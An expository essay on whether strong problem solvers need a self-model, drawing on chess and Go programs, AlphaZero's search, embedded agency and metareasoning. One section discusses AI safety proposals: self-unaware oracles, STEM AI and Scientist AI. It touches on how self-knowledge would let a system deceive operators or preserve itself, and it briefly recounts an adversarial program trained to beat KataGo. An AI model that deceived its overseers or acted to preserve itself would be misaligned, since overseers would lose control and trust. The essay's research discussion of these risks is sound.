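# Superhuman problem solvers with no representation of the solver

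## The claim that strong reasoning needs a self-model

Some computer programs solve hard problems better than any person can. Chess and Go programs beat world champions, SAT solvers decide whether a logical formula with a vast number of variables can be true, protein structure predictors work out a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence, and theorem provers produce proofs that a machine can check line by line. Most of these programs have no evident model of themselves. They bear on an old question in artificial intelligence (AI) and the philosophy of mind: whether highly capable reasoning requires an accurate self-model. The necessity claim is the view that it does. The solver is the program that produces the answer, including its search, networks and running computation. A self-model is information about the solver that the solver itself holds and uses to produce its output.

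In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that strong would need general intelligence and would be as temperamental as a person. If invited to play, it might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. That reply presupposes some sort of self-model, because boredom is a fact about the player that can't be learned by studying the board.

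The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, considered Hofstadter's prediction thoroughly disproved by Deep Blue, a chess computer that IBM built in the 1990s. He was writing after its first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov had won, but Deep Blue could beat almost anyone else, and Davis thought it rested on the narrowest possible principles. It could not learn or form abstractions, or even answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997, and *Blues for Deep Blue* (The Wilson Quarterly, 1998) recounts that some scientists hailed the victory as a landmark on the way to a machine with human intelligence. Kasparov disagreed. He later compared the machine's intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock, and added that a $50 program on a home computer could by then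 crush most grandmasters.

Hofstadter speculated that unbeatable chess requires general intelligence, and that general intelligence brings a temperament with it. Deep Blue refutes the first claim but not the second. Davis also defended what he took to be Hofstadter's deeper point, that a good reasoner must be able to step outside a problem and consider it from a higher level. Kasparov had won the first match this way, by finding the machine's weaknesses and exploiting them. Davis added that the point would hold even if a later program overcame this ability at chess. That is reasonable, but it turns the point into one about adaptability in general, which chess results no longer test. Hofstadter himself later asked what the victory was for. In James Somers's profile of him, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he grants that Deep Blue plays very good chess but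 denies that this reveals anything about how people play it. He is now objecting to the aims of AI research, and has given up his original prediction. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, extends the case against Hofstadter from chess to language models.

### How a game-playing program chooses a move

Deep Blue relied on look-ahead, which means working out the consequences of future moves before choosing the present one. Suppose a program can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. After A, the program's chances of winning are 0.7 with one reply and 0.2 with the other. After B, they are 0.5 and 0.4. A competent opponent picks the reply that is worst for the program, so A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.4, and the program plays B. Real programs carry the same calculation many moves deeper, and much of the ingenuity in their design goes into deciding which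 branches to skip.

The numbers in the example are values. The value of a situation is the expected final result from there, on a scale such as 0 for a loss and 1 for a win. It depends on how the players continue. A chess position worth 0.9 between two grandmasters might be worth 0.5 between two beginners who do not know how to win it. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in situation s. If z is the final result, the value of s under π is V(s) = E(z | s, π), the average result when play continues from s according to π.

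IBM's engineers largely wrote Deep Blue's method of evaluating positions by hand. Later programs learned theirs, often through self-play, in which a program learns from games against copies of itself. After each batch of games, the training procedure shifts the policy towards the moves that worked and the value estimates towards the actual results. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly in this way. Despite its name, self-play does not require a representation of a self, because the program receives its copy's moves just as it would receive any other opponent's.

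### Three forms of the necessity claim

The claim that strong reasoning needs a self-model has at least three versions, which differ in strength, and chess programs bear on each differently. The weak version is that some capable systems need a self-model. This is true because a robot that has to decide whether its own arm will fit through a gap needs one, and chess programs without self-models can't refute it, however many there are.

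The strong form of the claim is that all highly capable reasoning needs an accurate self-model. A single capable solver without one would refute this, and Deep Blue appears to be such a solver. A defender could deny that choosing chess moves is reasoning, but "reasoning" might then come to mean whatever programs without self-models cannot yet do, which would make the claim true by definition. A defender could instead argue that some component of Deep Blue amounts to a self-model, which can only be judged by examining the program.

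A middle form of the claim is that systems need a self-model if they generalise across many kinds of task or act in the world. One defender argues, in an online essay on robust agency, that an agent can act reliably in a changing or hostile environment only by actively maintaining a self distinct from that environment. In a contest of strategy, opponents try to predict a player's moves, so the player has to predict theirs while staying hard to predict. Thinking also uses up time and energy, and something has to bear that loss and weigh it against the benefit of thinking further. Finally, a system that keeps learning has to keep changing its own structure, and something has to stay fixed for the changes to fit together.

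The support for this hypothesis is mostly analogy, and the essayist admits that it is speculative. Bacteria regulate their internal state against a changing environment, firms exist because contracting for every task separately would cost too much, and cells function as parts of a larger organism because life among copies of themselves is more predictable. The "self" in the hypothesis also differs from a self-model, because a bacterium can maintain the boundary between itself and its surroundings with very little information about itself.

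The same writer exempts AlphaGo, accepting that people may well be able to build a capable system with no sense of self if it only plays one game, and doubting this only for systems expected to generalise. But Go has an opponent, and AlphaGo has limited time to compute its move, so the arguments from strategy and from limited thinking time ought to apply to it as much as to a general agent. If AlphaGo still manages without a self-model, the reason may be that the correct move in Go depends only on the position, rather than that the system is narrow. Poker separates the two explanations because it is as narrow as Go, but a player's own habits affect the result, since a player who becomes predictable loses money.

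### Systems that do not single themselves out

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2019) defines more exactly what it would mean to lack a self-model. He describes a system that builds a world model (an internal representation it uses to predict what it has not seen) from a large amount of data and answers questions. The system is self-unaware if its world model does not contain the system, any part of it or any of its consequences as "specially-flagged entities". Suppose it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico. It may learn from news stories that an AI project is using a supercomputer in Mexico, and may even make predictions about that project. But it would not conclude that it is the project, because its world model has no "me". A traditional agent that learns from rewards for its actions does not meet this definition, because its models give its own actions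 a special place.

Byrnes allows a self-unaware system to hold a lot of information about itself, as long as that information is in the third person. It might even read its own source code. Its predictions about itself would still be imperfect, because to get them exactly right it would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on forever.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objected in the discussion beneath the post. He argued that a system predicting what will happen in the world is often helped by knowing that it affects the world. Byrnes had given three examples of systems that could be self-unaware. Shah expected two of them, a distant descendant of the language model GPT-2 and a learning algorithm modelled on the brain, to become self-aware by Byrnes's own definition. He also saw no way to tell in advance whether a system would. Byrnes conceded that his remaining example,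 Solomonoff induction, an idealised and uncomputable method of prediction, was not clearly self-unaware either. He later came to think that cutting off reflective information might make a good world model harder to build, since a system benefits from a record of how it came to believe something.

Shah's objection is strong against a system that has to predict the whole world, because the system's own outputs affect what it predicts. It is weak against a chess program, because no fact about a chess position depends on the machine that analyses it. One participant in the same discussion distinguished the "Real World" of atoms from an "Algorithm Land" of variables and functions, and argued that a chess program looks ahead only in the second. Another doubted that the separation would hold in practice, and seemed to remember a program that won a competition by using so much memory that its rivals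 on the same computer ran out. That program had no information about the other processes on the machine. If the recollection is right, it is evidence against the safety of systems without self-models, but hardly any evidence against their competence.

AI researchers have argued about this claim mainly because solvers without a self-model could be safer. A system that represents nothing about itself would lack much of what it needs to protect itself or deceive its operators, and Byrnes held that a system cannot manipulate people or try to preserve itself if it does not know that it is a physical computation. Two proposals rely on a similar idea. STEM AI would train a powerful system only on problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and keep information about people out of its training. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out the other, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent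 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. As a precaution, they suggest asking it for predictions about a simulated world in which the system does not exist or does not affect anything, which would rule out self-fulfilling predictions such as an election forecast that sways the election. If the strong form of the necessity claim is true, neither proposal can yield a highly capable system. If only the middle form is true, both could still work, but for narrow tasks, which may not be what people want to buy. Introducing an interview with Bengio, Wiblin describes the demand for agents as the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI until recently, and reports that Bengio now believes he can turn the same honest predictor into a capable agent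 without losing its safety guarantees.

### Kinds of information a solver can hold about itself

Whether strong reasoning needs a self-model has no simple yes-or-no answer, because the term "self-model" covers too many things. A program that counts its own steps and a program that has worked out which data centre houses it both hold information about themselves, but hardly anyone would draw the same conclusions from the two. The five kinds below are a working division for comparing solvers and are not intended as a standard taxonomy.

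- Statistics on its own run. A solver can record how many possibilities it has examined, how long it has been running, or how often one line of search has ended in failure.
- Its own future actions. A solver can hold information about what it is going to do several steps from now. A deep look-ahead contains a great many moves that the solver could make later, and a forecast of the one that it will make is something further.
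- Its own reliability. This is information about how likely the solver's answers are to be wrong, and on which problems. A doctor who has learned that she tends to misread one type of X-ray has it about herself. It differs from the information that X-rays of that type are hard for everyone.
- Its policy as others see it. Opponents and partners draw conclusions from how a solver behaves, and the solver can take those conclusions into account. A poker player who bets only on strong hands will find that everybody folds, and to correct this she has to consider how her betting looks from across the table.
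- Itself as an object in the world. A solver can represent the fact that it is a program, that it runs on particular hardware, and that people read its output and can alter it or switch it off. Byrnes's flagged entity belongs here. So does most of what researchers call situational awareness, which the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning* defines as a model's knowledge of its own identity and its awareness of its environment, including the interfaces that connect it to the outside.

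A solver can have any one of these without the others. A program may keep exhaustive statistics on its run and have nothing else on the list. A language model may correctly name the company that built it but give no useful sign of which of its answers are wrong.

For each kind of information, one can ask whether a given solver contains it, whether the solver uses it, and whether it identifies that solver rather than any player or process in the same position. Reading a hand-written program's source code usually shows whether the information is present. Trained networks are harder to check because what they have learned is spread across a very large set of numbers, so researchers have to test whether they can recover a given fact from the network's internal activity.

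A program can contain information that it doesn't use. Many chess programs display how many positions they examine per second, but if the choice of move doesn't depend on this figure, a programmer could delete it without changing the play. The way to test whether a program uses a piece of information is to remove or alter it and see whether the output changes.

Whether the information picks out the solver is the easiest of the three to get wrong. A chess program playing White has to record whether White's king has moved, because a king that has moved can no longer castle. This record is about White, even though the program made White's moves, because another player who took over mid-game could use it unchanged. It belongs to the problem state, the full description of the problem on which the correct answer depends. A value learned by self-play is less clear-cut. It estimates the results of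 games between players who play as the program does, so it reflects the program's habits, but it would be just as accurate for any other pair of players with those habits.

A solver has a self-model of this kind if the answer to all three questions is yes. It may not need one, however, because removing the information could change its output without making it worse on average. To show that the self-model is necessary, one would have to show that the solver loses its strength without the information and that there is no other way to reach the same strength.

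## Problems whose state leaves the solver out

For some problems, the right answer doesn't depend on any fact about the solver. The last digit of 7 × 8 is 6 whether a child or a supercomputer does the multiplication, and however long it takes. Every problem in a closed domain is like this. The correct answer depends only on the problem state, and neither the solver's computation nor its nature changes that state.

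Let x be the problem state and f(x) the set of correct answers. The domain is closed if x does not describe the solver or its computation, x stays the same while the solver works, and f depends only on x. Deciding whether a logical formula can be true meets these conditions. So does predicting a protein's folded shape from its sequence, at least as researchers usually pose the problem.

The definition concerns the correct answers, which may differ from the answers a solver gives. A slow program and a fast one may well choose different moves in the same chess position. The fast one will probably be right more often, but its speed doesn't affect which moves are good.

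### The minimax value

Chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) are games of perfect information, which means that both players can see everything that has happened so far. They also involve no chance. Call the players Max and Min, and let z(s) be the result of a finished game s from Max's side, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every position s then has a minimax value V*(s):

- V*(s) = z(s) if the game is over;
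- V*(s) = the maximum of V*(s·a) over all legal moves a, if it is Max's turn;
- V*(s) = the minimum of V*(s·a) over all legal moves a, if it is Min's turn.

Here s·a is the position that results from move a. A correct move for Max is any move that attains the maximum. The calculation starts from finished games and works backwards, as Deep Blue's look-ahead did over a limited number of moves.

The formula doesn't refer to whoever is playing. Max and Min are the two sides of the board, and the rules of the game fix the legal moves and the final results. Unlike the value of a position under a policy, V* is its value under the best play from both sides, so it doesn't depend on any player's habits.

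The position s has to be complete for this to work. In chess, it must record more than where the pieces are, because the correct move can also depend on whether a player may still castle, how often the position has occurred before, and how many moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move.

Nobody can calculate V* for the opening position of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the number of possible states as about 10^47 for chess and 10^71 for shogi. A program therefore has to estimate V*, and the estimate can depend on the solver that made it even where the correct value does not.

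### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules and self-play alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists everything AlphaZero's neural network receives. For chess, the input is 119 eight-by-eight grids. Fourteen grids describe each of the last eight positions: six for the pieces of the player to move, six for the other player's pieces and two for repetitions. The remaining seven grids hold the colour of the player to move, the number of moves so far, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress.

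All of this belongs to the problem state. The network receives no clock reading, no name for its opponent, and nothing about the computer it runs on. The program turns the board to face whichever side is moving, so the six grids for the player to move hold White's pieces on one turn and Black's on the next, and don't represent "my pieces".

From this input, the network computes a pair (p, v) = f_θ(s), where θ stands for its adjustable numbers. The vector p gives a probability for each move, and v estimates the final result on a scale from −1 to 1. The program then builds a tree of possible continuations through a series of simulations. For every move a in every position s of the tree, it stores the following:

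- P(s, a), the probability that the network gave to the move;
- N(s, a), the number of simulations that have gone through the move;
- W(s, a), the sum of the results that those simulations estimated;
- Q(s, a) = W(s, a) / N(s, a), the average of those estimates.

Each simulation starts at the current position and goes down the tree. At each step it follows the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT, which *Chess AI* (2021) writes out in full:

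score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C(s) · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

N(s) is the total number of visits to moves from s. The value estimate Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula favours moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has rarely tried. C(s) sets the balance between the two and rises slowly as the search goes on. With the constant that *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) takes from DeepMind, 800 simulations raise C(s) by only about 0.04.

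Suppose that C(s) is 1 and a position has two legal moves and 16 visits. Move A has P = 0.7, 14 visits and an average of 0.30, so it scores 0.30 + 0.7 × 4/15, or about 0.49. Move B has P = 0.3, 2 visits and an average of 0.20, but it scores 0.20 + 0.3 × 4/3 = 0.60. The simulation follows B because its low visit count raises its score.

When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and runs the network on it. Every legal move from there starts with N, W and Q at zero and P taken from p. An AlphaZero-style program then uses v, whereas older versions of this kind of search played the game out to the end, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning Xiangqi Player with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) explains for a program that plays Chinese chess.

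The program then carries v back up the path, adding one to N and v to W for each move and recalculating Q. The sign of v flips at each turn because the players have opposing interests. In the example, suppose the new position is worth −0.4 to the player choosing between A and B. B's total falls from 0.4 to 0, its average becomes 0 and its score drops to about 0.31, so the next simulation follows A again.

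When the simulations end, the program plays the move with the most visits. During training, it runs 800 simulations per move and instead picks each move at random, with probability proportional to its visits, so the games vary.

The visit counts are information about the solver. They record what this search has done, and a new search of the same position would start again from zero. The program needs them because otherwise the bonus for neglected moves would never shrink and it would have no basis for its final choice. AlphaZero therefore has a self-model, but only in the minimal sense that it keeps statistics on its own run. Its domain is still closed because the correct move would be the same whatever the counts were. In a closed domain, the correct answer doesn't depend on facts about the solver, but the solver's method of finding it can use them.

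P and v are harder to classify. Training adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game and π is the share of visits that each move received. This moves v towards the actual result and p towards the choices of the search, while the last term keeps the network's numbers small. P is therefore a summary of what the program has tended to play, and v reflects the same habits. Where P and v depart from the minimax answer, those habits are errors.

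AlphaZero has no record of where its errors lie. Silver and colleagues suggest that its search compensates for them because Q is an average over many positions, so errors in different directions tend to cancel out. Strict minimax instead passes the largest error up to the top of the tree. They do not test this explanation separately. If it is right, the structure of the search reduces the effect of errors without the information about the solver's own reliability that one might expect this to require.

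AlphaZero trains by self-play, in which one network chooses the moves for both players, and nothing in the network's input marks either side as the program's own. In a match against another program, AlphaZero uses the same network to work out the opponent's replies and to choose its own moves.

### AlphaZero's results and its successors

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) reported the final results for AlphaZero. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, the chess program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It won 91.2% of its games against the shogi champion Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor in Go. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million or so, yet it outscored Stockfish even with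 a tenth of the thinking time. *Learning to Play* describes this as the first demonstration that a game program could be both general and strong. The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

AlphaZero is no longer the state of the art. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, Stockfish won the TCEC championship again in April 2026, beating a newcomer, Reckless, by 59 points to 41. In the previous final, it beat Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws. The Stockfish team has also borrowed from that design. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network, and the team trained the latest one on positions that a strong Leela network had scored.

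Hiru News' *AI programmes dashing hopes of second move shogi players* reports that a first-time entrant called Hisui beat 54 other programs to win the 2026 world computer shogi championship. The strongest publicly available Go networks probably come from the open-source KataGo project, which in July 2026 released a new type of network that is stronger than all its earlier ones.

Stockfish's lead has some bearing on the necessity claim because it shows that superhuman chess doesn't require AlphaZero's visit counts. Stockfish chooses moves by alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips branches that cannot affect the result. But it keeps other statistics on its run, such as which moves have proved useful elsewhere in the search, so the comparison does not show that a program could do without such statistics altogether.

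### A game in which thinking time changes the answer

A much simpler game shows how a domain stops being closed. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces four counters loses, because if she takes k, her opponent can take the remaining 4 − k. The same reply works against a player who faces 8, 12, 16 or 20, since it brings the pile to the next lower multiple of four. The right move from 21 counters is therefore to take 1 and leave 20, no matter who computes it.

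Now suppose one counter disappears for each second the solver spends on its first move, and the ordinary rules apply after that. A solver that needs two seconds faces 19 counters and must take 3 to leave 16.

| Seconds before the first move | Counters left | Right move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | Take 1 |
| 1 | 20 | None wins |
| 2 | 19 | Take 3 |
| 3 | 18 | Take 2 |
| 4 | 17 | Take 1 |

The answer now depends on the solver's speed as well as the starting pile, and more speed isn't always an advantage. A solver that finishes in one second faces a lost position and would do better to wait another second and then take 3.

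The solver doesn't necessarily need a model of its speed. If it has to commit to a number in advance, it needs a forecast of how long it will take. But if it can look at the pile again, it can work out the rule for every size of pile and apply it to the counters it sees at the end, provided that this last step takes almost no time. A programmer could also time the machine beforehand and write "take 3" into the code, in which case the programmer would hold the information about the solver that determined the answer. An open domain makes some fact about the solver relevant, but a defender of the necessity claim still has to show that the solver itself must hold that fact.

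### What opens a closed domain

In tournament chess, a player who runs out of time loses whatever the position. Leela lost this way twice in the 2025 TCEC final. *Season 28 superfinal games 41-50* (2025), from a blog that follows the championship, records that Leela failed to move in time in games 26 and 43, both of which were roughly level. The blog's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) describes the second position as drawn and gives a bug in time management as the suspected cause. The network probably evaluated the board well enough, but the full problem also included the remaining time and how much of it the program would use. Choosing how long to think is a separate task from choosing a move. Leela lost the match by 15 games, so the two lapses did not decide it.

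An opponent that adapts is a less obvious case. *Champion Model Is No Go* describes how researchers trained a program to defeat KataGo. Its moves, which even a middling human player could have countered, led KataGo to misjudge the game as won and end it too early, while the other side was ahead. The minimax value of each Go position had not changed, and a perfect player would not have been vulnerable. But KataGo is not perfect, and once an opponent had trained against it, its particular weaknesses affected the result. Finding the best move in Go remains a closed problem, but a player at the same board can also face the open problem of how to beat someone who has studied them.

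The solver also becomes part of the problem when its hardware can fail. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard points out that real agents depend on their environment for resources and pursue their goals less well once it has damaged them. In the counter game, if a long calculation were likely to overheat the machine, the best plan might be a short calculation with a less certain answer.

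A solver's output can also change its later inputs. In chess this is harmless, because the rules specify exactly what position follows each move. But when a route planner sends thousands of drivers down the same empty road, the road fills up, and whether the advice was good depends on how many people followed it. A map of the traffic when a driver asks for a route does not show that number, so the planner's own influence has become part of the problem.

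### Playing from outside and from inside

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant draw a more general version of this distinction in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They imagine Alexei playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to images. He is smart enough to hold the whole game in his mind. He never has to think about himself and can treat himself as an unchanging, indivisible atom.

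Emmy, by contrast, acts in the real world and is part of the environment she wants to improve, made of the same stuff as the rest of it. Since she is smaller than her environment, she can't store a complete model of it. Events can change her, she can change herself, and her choice of action is part of the world she is reasoning about. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded". Their main example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every environment that a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI, so AIXI cannot occur in any of the environments it considers.

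Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Hutter state the assumption behind the outside position in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015). A dualistic agent can affect its environment only through its actions, and the environment has access to nothing else about the agent. The ordinary counter game satisfies this assumption, but the version with vanishing counters does not, because the pile depends on how long the solver takes as well as on the move it makes.

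The outside position also avoids a problem that self-knowledge can cause when an agent compares its options. To choose well, an agent has to work out what would happen if it did things it will not in fact do. Demski and Garrabrant show how self-knowledge can interfere with this. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, cares only about money, and decides by searching for proofs about the consequences of each choice. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true simply because the agent does not take the $10. By Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, such an agent can prove this statement before it chooses if it searches for long enough, and it takes the $5 as a result.

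A chess program does not have this difficulty. The rules specify what follows from every legal move, including moves the program would never play, and it can try each one without predicting which it will choose. The $5 example concerns a simple theoretical agent and is not evidence that practical systems make this mistake, but it does count against the assumption that more accurate self-knowledge always improves reasoning.

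AlphaZero doesn't completely fit Alexei's description, because chess has far too many positions for any program to hold in memory. AlphaZero is therefore smaller than its problem, as Emmy is. But being smaller doesn't by itself make facts about AlphaZero relevant to the correct move. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the features of embedded agents are entangled, but in chess at least this one occurs without the rest.

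The computer that runs a chess program is as much a part of the physical world as Emmy. It draws power, gives off heat and eventually breaks down. Chess remains closed for the program because engineers replace the failing parts, tournament organisers accept only legal moves from it, and the rules don't cover anything else about the machine.

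## How search programs decide what to compute next

In a tournament, a chess program has limited time for the whole game and can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible lines of play. It therefore has to choose which line to examine next and when to stop and play. Computer scientists call such decisions about computation metareasoning, and they distinguish this metalevel problem from the object-level problem of which move to make.

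In chess, the object-level problem of finding the best move depends only on the position and the rules, but the metalevel problem of deciding what to compute next also depends on the program. The value of another second of search depends on how fast the program runs and what it has already worked out, which changes with every computation. If a chess program needs information about itself for any task, it should need it for deciding what to compute next.

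### The value of a computation

In 1968, J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed selecting computations by how much they can be expected to improve a decision (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012, *Selecting Computations*). Good wanted to control chess search this way. Russell and Wefald (1989) turned the idea into a working method in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*. They treat each step of a search as a decision, like a move on the board, and value it by its effect on the move the program plays.

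Let μ_i be the program's current estimate of the value of move i, and μ_i′ its estimate after a computation c. If the program plays as soon as c is finished, the value of the computation is

VOC(c) = E[max μ_i′] − max μ_i − cost(c)

where E is the average over the possible results of c.

Suppose a program estimates move A at 0.55 and move B at 0.50. A further computation would raise the estimate for B to 0.80 with probability 0.25 or lower it to 0.40 with probability 0.75. If the estimate rises, the program switches to B and gains 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. Otherwise it plays A, as it would have anyway, and gains nothing. The gross value of the computation is therefore 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. If the time it takes would be worth 0.02 later in the game, the net value is 0.0425 and the program should run the computation.

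Now suppose A stands at 0.85. The same computation could still raise B to 0.80, but the program would play A either way. The gross value is therefore zero, even though the program is as uncertain about B as before. Examining A can also be worthwhile, but only because it might show that A is worse than B, which would change the move.

To use the formula, a program needs a forecast of what its own computation will find. Russell's 1990 paper *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* describes how he obtained one for the board game Othello. His program used statistics, collected from Othello positions, about the relative value of the best position that can follow a given one. It repeatedly performed the computation with the highest net value until none had a positive net value, then played the move that looked best.

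Russell tested the program against a standard alpha-beta search that evaluated positions in the same way. Against a search six moves deep, his program won six games and lost two. It examined 76,371 positions to its opponent's 4,640,323, about one for every 60. Against a search two moves deep, each side won eight games and his program examined about a fifth as many positions. Eight or sixteen games are too few to measure playing strength precisely, but the difference in positions examined is large. These counts leave out the time his program spent calculating which position to examine. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, alpha-beta search and its variants still dominate Othello and chess.

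### The metalevel decision process

The formula above values one computation at a time. To plan a whole series of them, Hay and colleagues describe deliberation as a game that the program plays against its own uncertainty, which they call a metalevel decision process. It has these parts:

- A state is the list of results that the program has obtained so far, which fixes its current estimates.
- An action is either a further computation or the decision to stop.
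- The reward is −c for each computation, where c is its cost, and max μ_i when the program stops and plays the move with the best estimate.

In the simplest example, each computation simulates the rest of the game after one of the moves and ends in success or failure. The program starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each move. After s successes and f failures, its estimate for the move is (s + 1) / (s + f + 2). Three successes and one failure give 4/6, or about 0.67. The entire state consists of the success and failure counts for each move.

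The value of a rule for choosing computations is the average of max μ_i − cN, where max μ_i is the highest estimated value of any move when the program stops, N is the number of computations it has performed, and c is the penalty for each computation. Hay and colleagues prove that under the best rule, which maximises this average, the average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. If knowing the true value of every move would improve the decision by 0.1, and c is 0.001, the best rule uses at most 100 computations on average.

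A single run can last much longer. Suppose that one move succeeds exactly half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. Only the difference between the second move's successes and failures matters. If the penalty for each computation is small enough, the program should keep computing while that difference is −1, 0 or 1, and the difference can keep returning to zero. Very long runs are extremely unlikely, but the best rule sets no upper limit on the number of computations.

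### Why programs rarely metareason exactly

Finding the best rule for choosing computations is itself a computation, often a harder one than choosing the move. A program could first calculate whether that work is worth the time, but this calculation also takes time, so the same question arises again, without end. In practice, a programmer has to stop the regress by giving the program a fixed rule, which it applies without first evaluating the rule.

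Russell and Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that perfect rationality is the wrong standard for AI because no real system can meet it. They propose bounded optimality instead. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine and the same tasks. The designer can work this out before the program runs, so the program doesn't have to work out for itself that its way of thinking is the best available.

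The obvious shortcut is to value each computation as if it were the last, but this can badly undervalue computations that are useful only together. Suppose that move A is known to succeed 70% of the time and the program has no results yet for move B. One successful simulation would raise B's estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still below 0.70, so the shortcut gives the simulation no value. Two successes would raise the estimate to 3/4. They occur with probability 1/3 and would improve the choice by 0.05, so the pair is worth about 0.017. If the time used by each simulation is valued at 0.005, the program should run the first and, if it succeeds, the second, but a program using the shortcut runs neither.

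Russell and Wefald knew that the assumption does not hold in general, even though their program did well with it. Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule never continues when the best rule would stop, but it often stops too early. This problem is worse in Go and chess. Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, point out that when a program has already run many simulations, a single new result often can't change which move looks best.

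In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) measured the loss on a simple task. A program has to predict one of two outcomes and can first collect up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a penalty for each one. They gave the program a rule that combines the one-step value of a computation with the value of perfect information, and the program learned from practice how much weight to give each. When more than one piece of evidence was worth collecting, the learned rule performed 20.3% better on average than the one-step rule. It was never more than about 5% worse than the best possible rule, which the researchers could calculate exactly because the task was so small.

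A program that looks beyond its next computation also values moves differently. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, illustrate this with two rooms, one with two boxes of money and the other with five. The amounts are unknown, and all the boxes have the same expected value. Someone who must choose a room and then pick a box without looking inside has no reason to prefer either room. But someone who can look inside the boxes in the chosen room before picking one should choose the room with five, because the best of five is likely to be worth more than the best of two. Similarly, a position with many promising but unexamined continuations is worth more to a program that will have time to examine them.

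Sezener and Dayan calculate a *dynamic value* by assuming that the program will later resolve all its uncertainty, and a *static value* by assuming that it will learn nothing more. In tests on a small version of peg solitaire, the rule based on static values did best when the program could run few simulations. With many simulations, the rule based on dynamic values matched the best of the other methods. The better rule therefore depended on a fact about the solver, namely how much computing it was going to do. Both rules take a lot of calculation, and Sezener and Dayan suggest that they may be worth using only when each simulation also takes a lot of computing.

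### UCT and the slot machine

The best-known practical rule, UCT, did not come from metareasoning. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced it in 2006, and it is an ancestor of the rule by which AlphaZero picks moves to simulate. It adapts a solution to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to win as much as possible over many plays. At each position, the program simulates the move with the highest value of

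X̄_i + √(c · log n / n_i)

X̄_i is the average result of move i so far, n_i is the number of times the program has tried it, n is the total for all moves, and c here is a constant that sets how much the program explores. As in AlphaZero's rule, the second term brings the program back to moves it has neglected.

Only a chess program's final move affects the game, so a bad simulated move does no harm, whereas a gambler loses money on every bad pull of a slot machine. Tolpin and Shimony therefore distinguish *cumulative regret*, the total loss over all pulls, from *simple regret*, the expected loss from the final choice. UCT is designed to keep cumulative regret low, so it runs too many simulations of the move that already looks best. It also has no rule for when to stop, because bandit theory assumes that the gambler keeps playing.

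Tolpin and Shimony tested two replacements for UCT in choosing which of the currently available moves to simulate. They kept UCT for positions deeper in the tree, where the program needs accurate values more than a final choice. One replacement gives half of the simulations to the move that currently looks best and divides the rest equally among the others. The other replaces log n in UCT's formula with √n. After 10,000 simulations, log n is about 9 and √n is 100, so moves that have had few simulations are tried much more often. Both methods had lower simple regret than UCT in most of the tests, which used random trees and a problem about sailing across a lake.

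The same researchers worked with Hay and Russell on a rule closer to the value of computation. For a move i other than the current favourite, *Selecting Computations* puts an upper limit on the value of each further simulation:

((1 − X̄_best) / n_i) · 2 · exp(−1.37 · (X̄_best − X̄_i)² · n_i)

If the favourite averages 0.6 and another move averages 0.5, the weaker move's limit is about 0.07 after 10 simulations of that move. After 1,000, the limit is less than a billionth, because the gap is then very unlikely to be due to chance. A similar formula gives the favourite's limit. The program simulates the move with the highest limit and stops when every limit is below a fixed threshold.

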